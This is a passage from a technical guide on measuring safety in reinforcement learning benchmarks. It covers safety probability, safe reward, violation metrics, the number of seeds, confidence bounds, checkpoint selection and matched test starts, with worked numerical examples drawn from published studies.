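Safety probability is the closest match to a hard constraint, but a policy can raise it by doing nothing. In a task where a one-legged robot has to hop without exceeding a speed limit, Wagner and colleagues measured a safety probability of 1.0 for both their method and C-TRPO, but safe rewards of 860 and 4.2, respectively.

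Some papers report the violation rate instead of the safety probability. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) counts an episode as violating if it ever incurs a constraint penalty, and uses 100 test episodes by default. The rate can also be calculated per step. If a robot spends ten steps in a hazard in one of ten 1,000-step episodes, it violates the constraint in 10% of episodes but only 0.1% of steps. A paper should therefore state which denominator it uses. It should also give the number of episodes, because a safety probability estimated from a small test is very uncertain.

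### Time to first violation and largest violation

The average time to first violation depends heavily on how episodes without a violation are counted. Suppose one robot always violates a constraint at step 500, while another does so in one episode out of 100, at step 50. Averaging over only the episodes with a violation gives 500 for the first robot and 50 for the second. If each episode without a violation counts as 1,000 steps, the second robot's average is about 990.

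A curve showing the fraction of episodes with no violation so far at each step avoids this problem and contains more information. The two agents in the previous section both average 632 steps per episode, but their curves are very different. The curve for the agent with a 0.1% risk of violation at every step falls to 61% at step 500 and 37% at step 1,000, while the curve for the agent that fails only at the first step stays at 63%.

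The largest violation measures severity, which safety probability does not. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained a simulated vehicle to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of a lane. CPO kept it safe in 64.2% of test episodes and SAC-Lagrangian, which like PPO-Lagrangian learns how heavily to penalise violations, in 30.0%. But the largest sideways violation was 76.94 metres under CPO and 1.03 metres under SAC-Lagrangian. In a second task, a quadrotor had to stay below a 3-metre ceiling. A policy trained with a large penalty was safe in 99.9% of episodes, and its largest violation was 4 millimetres. An engineer could probably prevent a violation that small by setting the ceiling slightly lower in training.

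The largest violation observed tends to grow with the number of test episodes. If one episode in 1,000 contains a huge violation, a test of 100 episodes has about a 10% chance of including one, while a test of 10,000 episodes, the number Yun and colleagues ran for each method, almost certainly will. Largest violations are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of episodes.

### Return on clean episodes

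Leaving out failed episodes to separate performance from safety changes which situations the average covers. Suppose half of the starting layouts are easy and half are hard. Both policies below earn 20 points on an easy layout and 8 on a hard one when the episode doesn't fail.

| | Careful policy | Reckless policy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean episodes, easy layouts | 95% | 95% |
| Clean episodes, hard layouts | 95% | 5% |
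| Safety probability | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Return on clean episodes | 14.0 | 19.4 |
| Safe reward | 13.3 | 9.7 |

The reckless policy does no better than the other on any layout, but its average return on episodes without a violation is 39% higher because it fails on nearly all the hard layouts, so almost all the episodes counted are from easy ones. If the benchmark labels layouts by difficulty, it can average the violation-free episodes within each difficulty group and then average across groups, which gives both policies a return of 14. Otherwise, it can test all methods on the same layouts and compare two policies only on those that both completed without a violation.

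Averages over failed episodes have the same problem in reverse. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports violation magnitude, the average amount by which cost exceeds the limit in violating episodes. Suppose a policy exceeds the limit by 1 in nine episodes and by 11 in one other, so its violation magnitude is 2. If further training removes the nine mild violations, the policy is safer, but its violation magnitude rises to 11.

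### Two weaknesses of safe reward

Safe reward is the safety probability multiplied by the return on clean episodes, so a fast but risky agent can outscore a careful one, as in the previous section. The same happens with trained policies. In the harder Point Goal task of Safety-Gymnasium, Wagner and colleagues measured a safe reward of 2.2 for FOCOPS, a method that limits how far each update can move the policy, and 1.6 for their own method, SB-TRPO. But FOCOPS finished only 34% of episodes cleanly, while SB-TRPO finished 68%.

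The other weakness of safe reward, as in the earlier box-pushing task, is that a violation raises a negative return to zero. In a task with a swimming robot, C-TRPO finished 97% of episodes without a violation and had a safe reward of −18. TRPO-Lagrangian, trained with a cost limit of 15, violated the speed limit in every episode, so it scored 0 and would rank above C-TRPO on safe reward alone.

Both problems arise because the score for a failed episode, zero, is arbitrary. If a failed episode scores v instead, the average becomes

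$$\text{safe reward}+(1-\text{safety probability})\times v.$$

In Point Goal, FOCOPS leads when failures score v = 0, but SB-TRPO leads when v is below about −1.8. Adding 2 points to every return while still scoring failures as zero would also put SB-TRPO ahead, although neither policy's behaviour would change. Because v sets the benchmark's trade-off between return and safety, a designer should choose it deliberately.

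If the task has a clear goal, a benchmark can count safe successes instead of measuring reward. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) counts the trajectories that reach the goal while meeting every constraint. Unlike the return, this count stays comparable when a change to the environment makes the safe path longer. A motionless robot gets no credit, but the count doesn't reflect how quickly a robot reaches the goal.

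### Violations during training

None of these measures shows how many violations it took for a method to learn. Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the cost rate, which is the average cost over the whole of training, alongside the final policy's return and cost. They wanted it to cover everything the agent did, including exploration, and not only separate tests.

The simplest such measure is the total number of unsafe steps. If cost measures an amount and τ is the highest safe value, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, add up the excess over K episodes of H steps:

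$$C(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\big(c(s_h^k)-\tau,\,0\big).$$

With τ = 0.3, a step with a cost of 0.5 adds 0.2, and a step with a cost of 0.1 adds nothing. Without the maximum, those two steps would cancel out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) also measures violation without letting safe steps offset unsafe ones. An agent cannot avoid every violation while it is learning about the environment, so a reasonable goal is for the total violation to level off. Xiong and colleagues prove that, over long training, their algorithm's total grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as much training should about double the bound.

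The total number of unsafe steps doesn't show whether they were consecutive or scattered. Eckel and colleagues therefore proposed the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, which is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in an episode, averaged over episodes. A robot that slides into a hazard for 20 steps scores 20, while one that touches hazards 20 separate times for one step each scores 1. However, a single safe step breaks a run, so a robot that repeatedly spends nine steps inside a hazard and one outside scores only 9, even though it is in danger 90% of the time.

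*CSPO* (2026) divides training into epochs, each covering a batch of episodes, and calls an epoch unsafe if its average cost exceeds the limit. It reports the fraction of unsafe epochs after the first 30% of training, the time taken to return to safety, and how much performance the policy keeps during recovery. With a limit of zero, one violation makes an epoch unsafe, so the fraction of unsafe epochs depends on the batch size. If a policy has a 99% chance of avoiding violations in each episode, 18% of epochs would be unsafe with 20 episodes per epoch, and 63% with 100.

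### Speed and overshoot in CRAX

Two measures in the CRAX paper summarise the whole course of training. Tomilin and colleagues write R̂(t) and Ĉ(t) for the policy's average return and cost after t training steps, and d for the cost limit. Over training from T₀ to T₁,

$$\text{RewEff}=\frac{1}{\hat R^{*}(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\hat R(t)\,dt,\qquad
\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt.$$

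Reward efficiency (RewEff) is the average return during training divided by R̂*, the best final return that any compared method except unconstrained PPO achieved on the task. The final return is the average over the last tenth of training. If the best method's return rises steadily from 0 to 100, its efficiency is about 0.5. A method that reaches 60 almost immediately and then stays there scores about 0.6, which is higher even though its final policy is much worse. Adding a method with a final return of 200 would roughly halve both scores. The measure also fails when returns are negative. For example, if the best final return is −10, a policy that always earns −20 has an efficiency of 2.

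Cumulative violation (CumViol) is the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the cost limit. With a limit of 25, a policy that spends half of training at a cost of 50 and the other half at 10 scores 0.5. Time spent below the limit does not offset time spent above it. But the cost at each point in training, Ĉ(t), is an average over episodes, so low-cost episodes can offset very unsafe ones at the same point.

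Tomilin and colleagues calculated both measures for four methods on the easiest level of eight tasks, with ten seeds per method. P3O, which increases its penalty on cost when the policy exceeds the limit, had the highest mean reward efficiency (0.59). PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.51, and PPOPID, a version that adjusts the weight on cost more responsively, scored 0.48. FOCOPS was the most efficient on three tasks but barely learned on three others.

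According to Tomilin and colleagues, P3O also had the most cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle. They add that no method ever exceeded the limit on Humanoid Height or Walker Pathway, so P3O can only have tied there, which leaves five tasks on which it was clearly the worst. On Humanoid Velocity, where a walking figure must not move too fast, P3O's average overshoot was larger than the limit itself, which was 25. All four methods satisfied the limit on that task by the end, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout. FOCOPS was one of the methods that barely learned the task, however, so staying within the limit doesn't show that it explored skilfully.

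### What termination does to the measures

A policy's safety probability, safe reward and return on clean episodes do not depend on whether a violation ends the episode, because nothing after the first violation counts toward them. The other measures change when the first violation has a cost of 1 and ends the episode.

| Measure | Under termination on violation |
|---|---|
| Average cost | Equals 1 minus the safety probability |
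| Time to first violation | Keeps its meaning, and equals the episode length unless success can also end an episode |
| Largest violation | Shows only the depth of the first unsafe step |
| Total unsafe steps in training | Becomes the number of failed episodes |
| Longest unsafe run | Is 1 in a failed episode and 0 in a clean one, so its average is the failure rate |
| Cumulative violation | Is always zero if the cost limit is 1 or more, and undefined if the limit is zero |
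| Reward efficiency | Combines learning speed with survival |

The number of failed episodes is meaningful only when training lasts a fixed number of steps. In a million steps, an agent that always fails after 100 steps fails 10,000 times, and one that always fails after 1,000 steps fails 1,000 times. If training instead lasted 10,000 episodes, both would fail 10,000 times.

A simple replacement for cumulative violation is the failure rate averaged over training. If a policy's failure rate falls steadily from 100% to 0%, the average is 50%.

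### Three ways to rank methods

Suppose a benchmark has to rank four policies.

| Policy | Safety probability | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|
| Motionless | 1.00 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.99 | 11 |
| Quick | 0.93 | 17 |
| Reckless | 0.55 | 22 |

Ranking by safety, with reward only as a tie-break, ranks the motionless policy first. It also lets a difference of 0.001 in safety probability outweigh any difference in reward. Treating close safety probabilities as ties helps, but it can produce a cycle. Suppose probabilities within 0.05 count as equal, and policies A, B and C have safety probabilities of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.84 and rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Then B beats A on reward, C beats B on reward, and A beats C on safety. To avoid the cycle, the benchmark can choose the policy with the highest reward among those within 0.05 of the safest.

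The benchmark can instead set a required safety probability and rank the policies that meet it by reward. The careful policy wins if the required probability is 0.95, and the quick one wins if it is 0.90. This approach is common with soft constraints. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) accepts a policy if its average cost divided by the cost limit is at most 1, following the rule of DSRL, a benchmark for learning from recorded data. That division is impossible with a limit of zero, so a hard-constraint benchmark needs a required safety probability instead.

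The cut-off discards information about how safe each policy was. Across CRAX's 24 combinations of task and difficulty level, P3O had the highest reward among policies with a cost below 25 eight times, more than any other method. But it met that limit in only 71% of cases, while PPO-Lagrangian met it in 96% and had the highest reward twice. A lenient cut-off also lets unsafe policies win. Wagner and colleagues highlight the best safe reward among methods with a safety probability of at least 50%. In Point Goal, a version of SB-TRPO that learns to estimate state values had a safe reward of 5.0 and a safety probability of 0.51. It would narrowly qualify and beat every other method they tested, despite being unsafe in almost half its episodes. The application should determine the required safety level, and the benchmark's designer should fix it before seeing any results. If no method reaches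 it, the benchmark should report no winner.

A plot with safety probability on one axis and reward on the other shows the trade-off between them. The designer can discard a policy if another is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. None of the four policies in the table can be discarded this way, so the plot does not identify a single best policy. Even the motionless policy remains, because no other policy finishes every episode without a violation and earns more reward.

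A fair plot shows several settings of each method, because a single point may reflect the choice of setting more than the quality of the method. SB-TRPO, for example, requires each update to achieve a chosen fraction of the greatest possible cost reduction. At a fraction of 0.75, the version without value estimates scored 1.6 in Point Goal with 68% clean episodes, while the version with them scored 5.0 with 51%. When Wagner and colleagues raised the fraction to 0.8 for the version with value estimates, it scored 1.7 with 69%, nearly the same as the other version at 0.75.

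For a hard constraint, a required safety level is the best basis for a single ranking. The plot should appear beside the ranking so that readers can apply a different level. Its reward axis should show average return, because safe reward already includes safety probability and plotting it would count safety twice.

### A minimum set of numbers

The following measures are enough to calculate most of the others. The example policy earns 0.02 points per step in the hard version of PointGoal1 and has a 0.01% chance of a violation at each step.

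| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Clean episodes out of all test episodes | 905 of 1,000 |
| Average return, with the episode ending at a violation | 19.0 |
| Safe reward, and the score given to a failed episode | 18.1, with failures scored as 0 |
| Average time to first violation, with clean episodes counted as the time limit | 952 steps |
| Average cost and largest violation when the same policy continues after violations | 1.0 and 14 cm |
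| Failed training episodes and total training steps | 41,000 in 20 million steps |
| Clean episodes and average return of a motionless robot | 1,000 of 1,000, and 0 |

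## Seeds, test episodes and averaging

The policy at the end of the previous section finished 905 of 1,000 test episodes without a violation. Another 1,000 episodes would probably give a similar count, because the 95% interval for this policy's safety probability runs from about 0.885 to 0.922. But training the same method again with a different seed might produce a policy that finishes 990 episodes without a violation, or only 300. Estimating how reliably a method produces safe policies therefore requires training it with several seeds, because test episodes only measure how safe one trained policy is.

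### Why more episodes cannot replace more seeds

Suppose a researcher trains S policies with different seeds and tests each in N episodes. Let p be a policy's true violation rate per episode. If σ is the standard deviation of p between seeds, the standard error of the average measured rate is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{S}+\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{S\,N}},$$

where the bar means an average over seeds. Extra episodes shrink only the term that contains N, while extra seeds shrink both.

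For example, suppose the violation rate p averages 10% across seeds, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of p(1 − p) is then 0.08.

| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 4.8 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4.5 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 2.4 points |

Running 20 times as many episodes per seed reduces the standard error by 7%, but using four times as many seeds halves it.

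A researcher can treat each seed's average as one data point. The spread of those averages already includes both kinds of random variation, so there is no need to estimate the two terms separately.

### From five seeds to a hundred

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. A statistical test gave p = 0.0016, which a reader would normally take as strong evidence that the groups came from different algorithms.

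Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer pointed out in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues had reviewed used five seeds or fewer. They treated the number of seeds as a question of statistical power, which is the probability that an experiment detects a difference that really exists. To detect a difference Δ between two methods whose scores have a standard deviation σ across seeds, the usual formula for the number of seeds per method is

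$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx 15.7\,\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\Big)^2,$$

where the z values come from the normal distribution and the approximation is for a significance level α of 5% and a power 1 − β of 80%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for models that have already had their main training, applies this calculation to scores with a standard deviation of 5 points. A gain of 5 points needs 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points needs 44, and a gain of 2 points needs about 99.

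If safety probability varies by 10 points between seeds, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 63 seeds per method. A hard constraint may require even more, because the formula assumes that average scores are roughly normally distributed. They can be far from normal if most seeds produce no violations and a few produce many.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They drew smaller samples from those runs to see how much a typical paper's results would vary. The median score across games needed 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. Few laboratories can run that many, so they recommended reporting interval estimates and replacing the median with the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of the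 scores, which varies less between samples.

Repeating a whole experiment shows the problem more directly. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained PPO-Lagrangian to drive in the MetaDrive simulator, with and without an extra reward from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. In the hardest setting, the extra reward lowered the share of episodes with a cost above 100 from 31.6% to 19.4% across ten seeds, an improvement of 12.2 points. But when they trained two sets of policies with the same configuration, this share differed by 11.5 points on the four seeds that both sets used. They therefore trust the direction of the improvement more than its size. Reusing a seed may not reproduce a result because, as Agarwal and colleagues note, graphics processors can add randomness that the seed does not control.

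### The CRAX seed study

Tomilin and colleagues used CRAX's fast simulator to measure this uncertainty for safe reinforcement learning. They trained eight methods with 20 seeds each on the easiest level of all eight tasks. The 95% interval around the average final score had a half-width of about 90% of that average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. These percentages are averaged over methods, tasks, and both return and cost.

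With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% in Point Goal and Point Circle, but about 30% in Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because some runs never learned a useful policy. Tomilin and colleagues judged that seeds beyond five brought little improvement on most tasks, but used ten for their main results.

On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results and later runs did not. For example, if one training run in five fails, three runs will all succeed 51% of the time, and their interval will not reflect the failure rate.

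CRAX episodes continue after constraint violations, so the study measures the uncertainty of return and total cost, not of the probability that a policy stays safe. For a hard constraint, the 22% figure for five seeds can be far too low. If four policies never violate the constraint and a fifth violates it in half its episodes, the average violation rate is 10% and the half-width of its confidence interval is 278% of that average.

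Three seeds are also too few for the bootstrap, a common way to calculate intervals. It draws many new sets of seeds from the observed ones, allowing repeats, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of their averages. With three different scores, one set in 27 (3.7%) contains only the lowest score, and equally many contain only the highest. The method cuts off 2.5% at each end, so the interval always runs from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are symmetric around the true average, all three fall on the same side of it in a quarter of experiments, and the supposed 95% interval then misses it. Agarwal and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow in their Atari data.

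In Tetteh and Fleming's experiments on MetaDrive's easiest setting, with three seeds per method, the extra reward raised the share of very costly episodes from 14.0% to 32.7%. The bootstrap interval for the increase ran from 5.3 to 35.3 points, which excludes zero. They also used a permutation test, which measures how often a random regrouping of the runs would give a difference at least as large. There are only 20 ways to assign six runs to two methods, three each, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. With five seeds per method, the minimum is 0.004.

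Large benchmarks need even more seeds because they make many comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for this, for example by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons. Comparing seven safe methods with PPO on eight tasks takes 56 comparisons. If none of the methods differed from PPO, about three comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. The corrected level is 0.05/56, or about 0.0009, which a permutation test cannot reach with fewer than seven seeds per method.

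### Averaging over seeds

Suppose a method earns returns of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100 with five seeds. The mean is 20, and both the median and the IQM are 0. The usual interval for a mean, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also gives, is

$$\bar X\pm t_{n-1,\,0.975}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where n is the number of seeds, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t is 2.776 for five seeds. Here s is 44.7 and s/√n is 20, so the interval is 20 ± 55.5, or about −36 to 76. If the task cannot give a negative return, the lower part of this interval is impossible.

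The following table compares these returns with the violation rates of another method, which are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.5.

| Summary | Returns | Violation rates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20 | 0.10 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| IQM | 0 | 0 |
| 95% t-interval for the mean | −36 to 76 | −0.18 to 0.38 |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the mean | 0 to 60 | 0 to 0.30 |
| Worst seed | 0 | 0.5 |

Reporting that one run in five succeeded describes the returns more clearly than any average. The mean makes the learning look mediocre, although no policy scored near 20, and the IQM makes the method look as if it never works. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples of successes and failures, puts the chance that a new run succeeds between 4% and 62%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of interval for the chance that a new seed succeeds. With no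 successes in 50 seeds, the interval runs from 0 to 7.1%.

The IQM is misleading for the violation rates because it discards the only policy that committed a violation and so gives the method a perfect score. Agarwal and colleagues recommended the IQM for combining scores from many games, where one unusual game can dominate the mean. Under a hard constraint, the unusual run may be the most important result, so a benchmark that reports the IQM must also report the worst seed.

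Computing the interval over individual episodes would also hide the problem. If each of the five policies ran 1,000 episodes, 500 of the 5,000 would contain a violation. Treating all 5,000 as independent gives an interval of 9.2% to 10.9%. Resampling whole seeds gives 0 to 30%, which is correctly wider because all the violations came from one training run.

The same pattern appears in the results of Yun and colleagues, who trained ten policies with each method. On the quadrotor task, CPO was safe in 70.0% of all test episodes, with an IQM of 83.3% across seeds and a worst seed of 0%. On the lane-keeping task, SAC-Lagrangian was safe in 30.0% of episodes, with an IQM of 16.7% and a worst seed of 0%. If the IQM drops the two lowest and two highest of the ten seeds, these figures match seven policies that are always safe and three that are never safe for CPO, and the reverse for SAC-Lagrangian.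 In both cases the IQM moves the result towards the majority of seeds and makes the method look more consistent than it is.

On the lane-keeping task, model predictive shielding, which switches to a backup controller when an action looks unsafe, failed at similar rates across seeds. It was safe in 97.8% of episodes, and its worst seed was safe in 96.8%. Every policy failed occasionally, so training more policies and choosing the best would help little. With CPO on the quadrotor, by contrast, a short test might be enough to separate the good policies from the bad.

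The worst seed's result, like the largest violation, can be compared only between samples of the same size. If one training run in ten produces an unsafe policy, the chance of seeing at least one is 41% with five seeds and 88% with 20. Reporting the violation count for every seed takes one line per method and lets readers calculate any summary they prefer.

### When the test finds no violations

A policy that finishes every test episode cleanly may still be unsafe. If its true violation rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

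$$(1-p)^n=0.05\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Clean episodes, with no violations | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

A policy with a violation rate above 5.8% has less than a 5% chance of completing 50 test episodes without a violation. When n episodes contain no violations and n is large, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is close to 3/n, so ruling out rates above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation. If 1,000 episodes contain one violation, the bound rises from 0.30% to 0.47%.

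In this calculation, n is the number of independent episodes, so repeating an episode doesn't increase it. Suppose an environment has 20 fixed layouts and no other randomness, and the policy always chooses the same action in the same situation. Running 1,000 episodes then repeats the same 20 results 50 times. If the 20 layouts are a random sample from a much larger set, the correct bound for the larger set uses n = 20 and is 14%.

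The researcher also has to fix the length of the test in advance and report the result whatever it is. A policy that violates the constraint in 0.1% of episodes has a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-episode test without a violation, so a researcher who repeats the test until the policy passes will usually need only a few attempts.

### Pooling episodes across seeds

If ten seeds each produce a policy that finishes 100 test episodes without a violation, the combined 1,000 episodes do not show that the method's violation rate is below 0.30%. That conclusion would be correct if all the episodes came from one policy, but they came from only ten training runs.

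Suppose one training run in ten produces a policy that commits a violation in every episode, and the other nine produce perfectly safe ones. The method's overall violation rate is then 10%. An experiment with ten seeds has a 0.9^10, or 35%, chance of including only safe policies. In that case all its test episodes are free of violations, whether there are 100 or a million per policy. The pooled bound of 0.30% is therefore wrong in 35% of such experiments, although a 95% bound should be wrong in at most 5%.

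Different claims need different bounds. The following table assumes that no policy committed a violation and that each had its own random starting states.

| Quantity | 10 seeds, 100 episodes each | 10 seeds, 1,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate of one particular policy | Below 3.0% | Below 0.30% |
| Average violation rate of these ten policies | Below 0.30% | Below 0.03% |
| Chance that a newly trained policy fails the same test | Below 26% | Below 26% |

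The last row applies the zero-violation formula to 10 seeds instead of to episodes. Anyone who plans to retrain the method needs this bound, and running more test episodes cannot lower it. It falls below 10% with 29 seeds and no failures, and below 5% with 59 seeds and no failures.

A mathematical proof can support a stronger claim than the seeds alone. Yun and colleagues' own method, PS2-RL, was safe in all 1,000 test episodes for each of ten seeds. These tests alone can't rule out a 26% chance that a newly trained policy fails. But the method corrects every action so that a safe recovery remains possible, and under the assumptions of their proof, this makes any policy safe, however badly trained. The tests mainly check that the assumptions hold and that the software works.

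Running several seeds tests the reliability of only the parts of training that researchers repeat for each seed. In a harder version of the quadrotor task, Yun and colleagues trained one backup policy and used it with all ten seeds of the main policy. Their results therefore show only how reliably the main policy trains, since they didn't retrain the backup policy.

### Choosing which policy to test

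A training run produces many versions of a policy, and researchers save some of them as checkpoints. Benchmark designers have to specify which version to score.

HASARD averages its main results over the last ten data points of training and over five seeds. This reduces the effect of fluctuations late in training, but the average may not describe any policy that someone could deploy. For example, if nine late versions of a policy never commit a violation and a tenth does so in half its episodes, the average violation rate is 5%.

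In the CRAX experiments, Tomilin and colleagues instead tested the final policy in 128 episodes. The resulting score describes a real policy, but it depends on exactly when training stopped. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* reports how much returns varied over the last 20 of 501 checkpoints. For methods based on deep Q-networks, which use neural networks to estimate the value of each action, the return of a typical seed had a standard deviation between 5.1 and 21.0 points. For the paper's own method, it was at most 0.6. Scoring only the final checkpoint therefore made the deep Q-network results much more variable.

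Reporting the best checkpoint biases the safety estimate upward. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, each with a true violation rate of 20%, and a researcher tests each in ten episodes. Any one checkpoint has an 11% chance of finishing all ten without a violation, and there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 20 does so. The researcher would then report a safety probability of 100% for a policy whose true value is 80%.

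Agarwal and colleagues found that the choice of which evaluation score to report had affected published rankings. The paper on CURL, an Atari method, reported a higher median score for CURL than for an older method, DER, but it had used CURL's maximum score over several evaluations. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than the published CURL result.

For each of ten seeds, Yun and colleagues chose one checkpoint using ten-episode evaluations, then tested it in 1,000 episodes. Ten episodes are too few to choose well, since a policy that commits violations in 20% of episodes has an 11% chance of completing all ten without one. But the longer test measures the chosen policy without selection bias, as long as it uses new episodes.

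| Protocol | What the score describes | Bound for one policy if the test finds no violations |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the last ten training points | Behaviour late in training | None, since no single policy has had a separate test |
| Final policy, 128 episodes | The last version | 2.3% |
| Best checkpoint on its selection episodes | Partly skill and partly luck | None, since the same episodes selected the policy |
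| Selected checkpoint, 1,000 new episodes | The chosen version | 0.30% |

Selecting a checkpoint within each seed is a legitimate part of a method if the researchers describe it, but selecting among seeds can hide violations. The method with violation rates of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.5 would appear to have no violations if the last seed were left out. Henderson and colleagues criticised papers that reported only the best few of several runs.

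### Matched starting states

When two policies face different starting states, one may look safer because it happened to get easier ones. Testing both from the same starting states removes much of this chance variation.

Suppose policy A finishes 900 of 1,000 episodes cleanly and policy B finishes 880. If their starts are different, the 95% interval for the difference of 2.0 points runs from −0.7 to 4.7, so the result is inconclusive. Now suppose they had the same starts, with these results:

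| | B clean | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| **A clean** | 875 | 25 |
| **A violates** | 5 | 95 |

The policies differ on only 30 starts, and A does better on 25 of them. Let b be the number of starts where only A is clean, and c the number where only B is clean. The standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{\sqrt{30-0.4}}{1000}\approx 0.0054,$$

so the interval runs from 0.9 to 3.1 points and A is clearly safer. Without matched starts, the researcher would need more than six times as many episodes to reach the same precision. But this compares two trained policies. A claim that one method is safer than another still needs many seeds.

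Setting the same seed in the test environment does not guarantee that episodes start the same way. Tetteh and Fleming found that requesting the same seed in Bullet Safety-Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks, did not reproduce the same initial observation. In their task, a car had to reach a goal among eight puddles and a moving box. Because they could not match episodes between methods, they ran 200 episodes per trained policy, instead of the 50 they used in MetaDrive, and treated the episodes as separate random samples.

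MetaDrive drew new traffic at every reset, even on the same map, and carried some information from one episode into the next. Tetteh and Fleming made the traffic repeatable and created a new simulator for each episode. When they repeated five episodes, the returns, costs and lengths were identical. They also found that when they requested scenarios 10,000 to 10,049 for testing, the simulator loaded scenarios 0 to 49 from the training pool. It divides the scenario number by the pool size, 10,000, and uses the remainder.

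An earlier version of the test used random traffic, a shared simulator and only 20 episodes per policy. In that version, the extra reward appeared to reduce the share of very costly episodes in the medium setting from 41% to 26%. In the final version, the share rose slightly with the extra reward, from 26% to 28%. The trained policies also changed between versions, so the changes to the test may not explain the whole difference.

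A designer can check for these problems by running the same policy twice from each of several starts, with random exploration switched off. The initial observations should match, and every later step should match too if the environment fixes all later random events. The designer should run some unrelated episodes before the second run, because otherwise the check may miss a simulator that carries information over between episodes. The designer should also record which scenario the simulator loaded, not just the number requested.

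Sharing starts between seeds makes rare dangerous starts easier to miss. Yun and colleagues tested the policies for the harder quadrotor task on the same 1,000 initial states as those for the original task, which makes the two sets of results easier to compare. But if one start in 2,000 is dangerous, a random set of 1,000 will include no dangerous starts 61% of the time, and every policy tested on that set will avoid the danger by luck. Ten separate sets would all miss it less than 1% of the time. If ten policies share 1,000 starts and none violates a constraint, the upper bound on their average violation rate is therefore about 0.30%, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 separate starts would give. A benchmark can give each seed number its own set of starts and use that set for every method, so that methods are still compared on the same starts and ten seeds cover 10,000 of them.

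### Dividing the computing budget

Testing usually takes much less computation than training. Yun and colleagues trained each quadrotor policy for 1.5 million steps, while 1,000 test episodes of 106 steps each take 106,000 steps, or 7% as many. Each policy took almost 13 hours to train on one graphics processor, so ten seeds took more than five days. Training 59 seeds, enough to bring the bound on the probability of a failed training run below 5%, would take about a month.

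A fast simulator makes it practical to train with many seeds. In CRAX, a full PPO run of 500 million steps on Reacher Reach takes 13 minutes on one GPU, so 59 seeds would take about 13 hours. For the hard version of PointGoal1, a reasonable minimum is ten seeds with 1,000 new test episodes each. If the simulator is fast enough to allow more, more training runs are a better use of the time than longer tests, unless the aim is to certify one particular policy.

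## Making the comparison between methods fair

Enough seeds and test episodes can show that one method scored higher than another, but not that its way of handling safety caused the difference. The higher score could also come from better tuning, a more suitable cost limit, extra knowledge of the environment or more training data.

### A general setting that reversed a ranking

In CRAX's Point Push task, a robot pushes a block to a goal while avoiding hazards. Tomilin and colleagues trained four methods on the task's easiest level with a cost limit of 25, changing one setting at a time and using three seeds for each value. One setting was PPO's clip. An update gains nothing by changing an action's probability by more than 30% at a clip of 0.3, or by more than 10% at 0.1. Another was the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly the policy is rewarded for keeping its actions random.

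| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | PPOPID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: clip 0.3, entropy coefficient 0.005 | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Clip 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | Has no clip |
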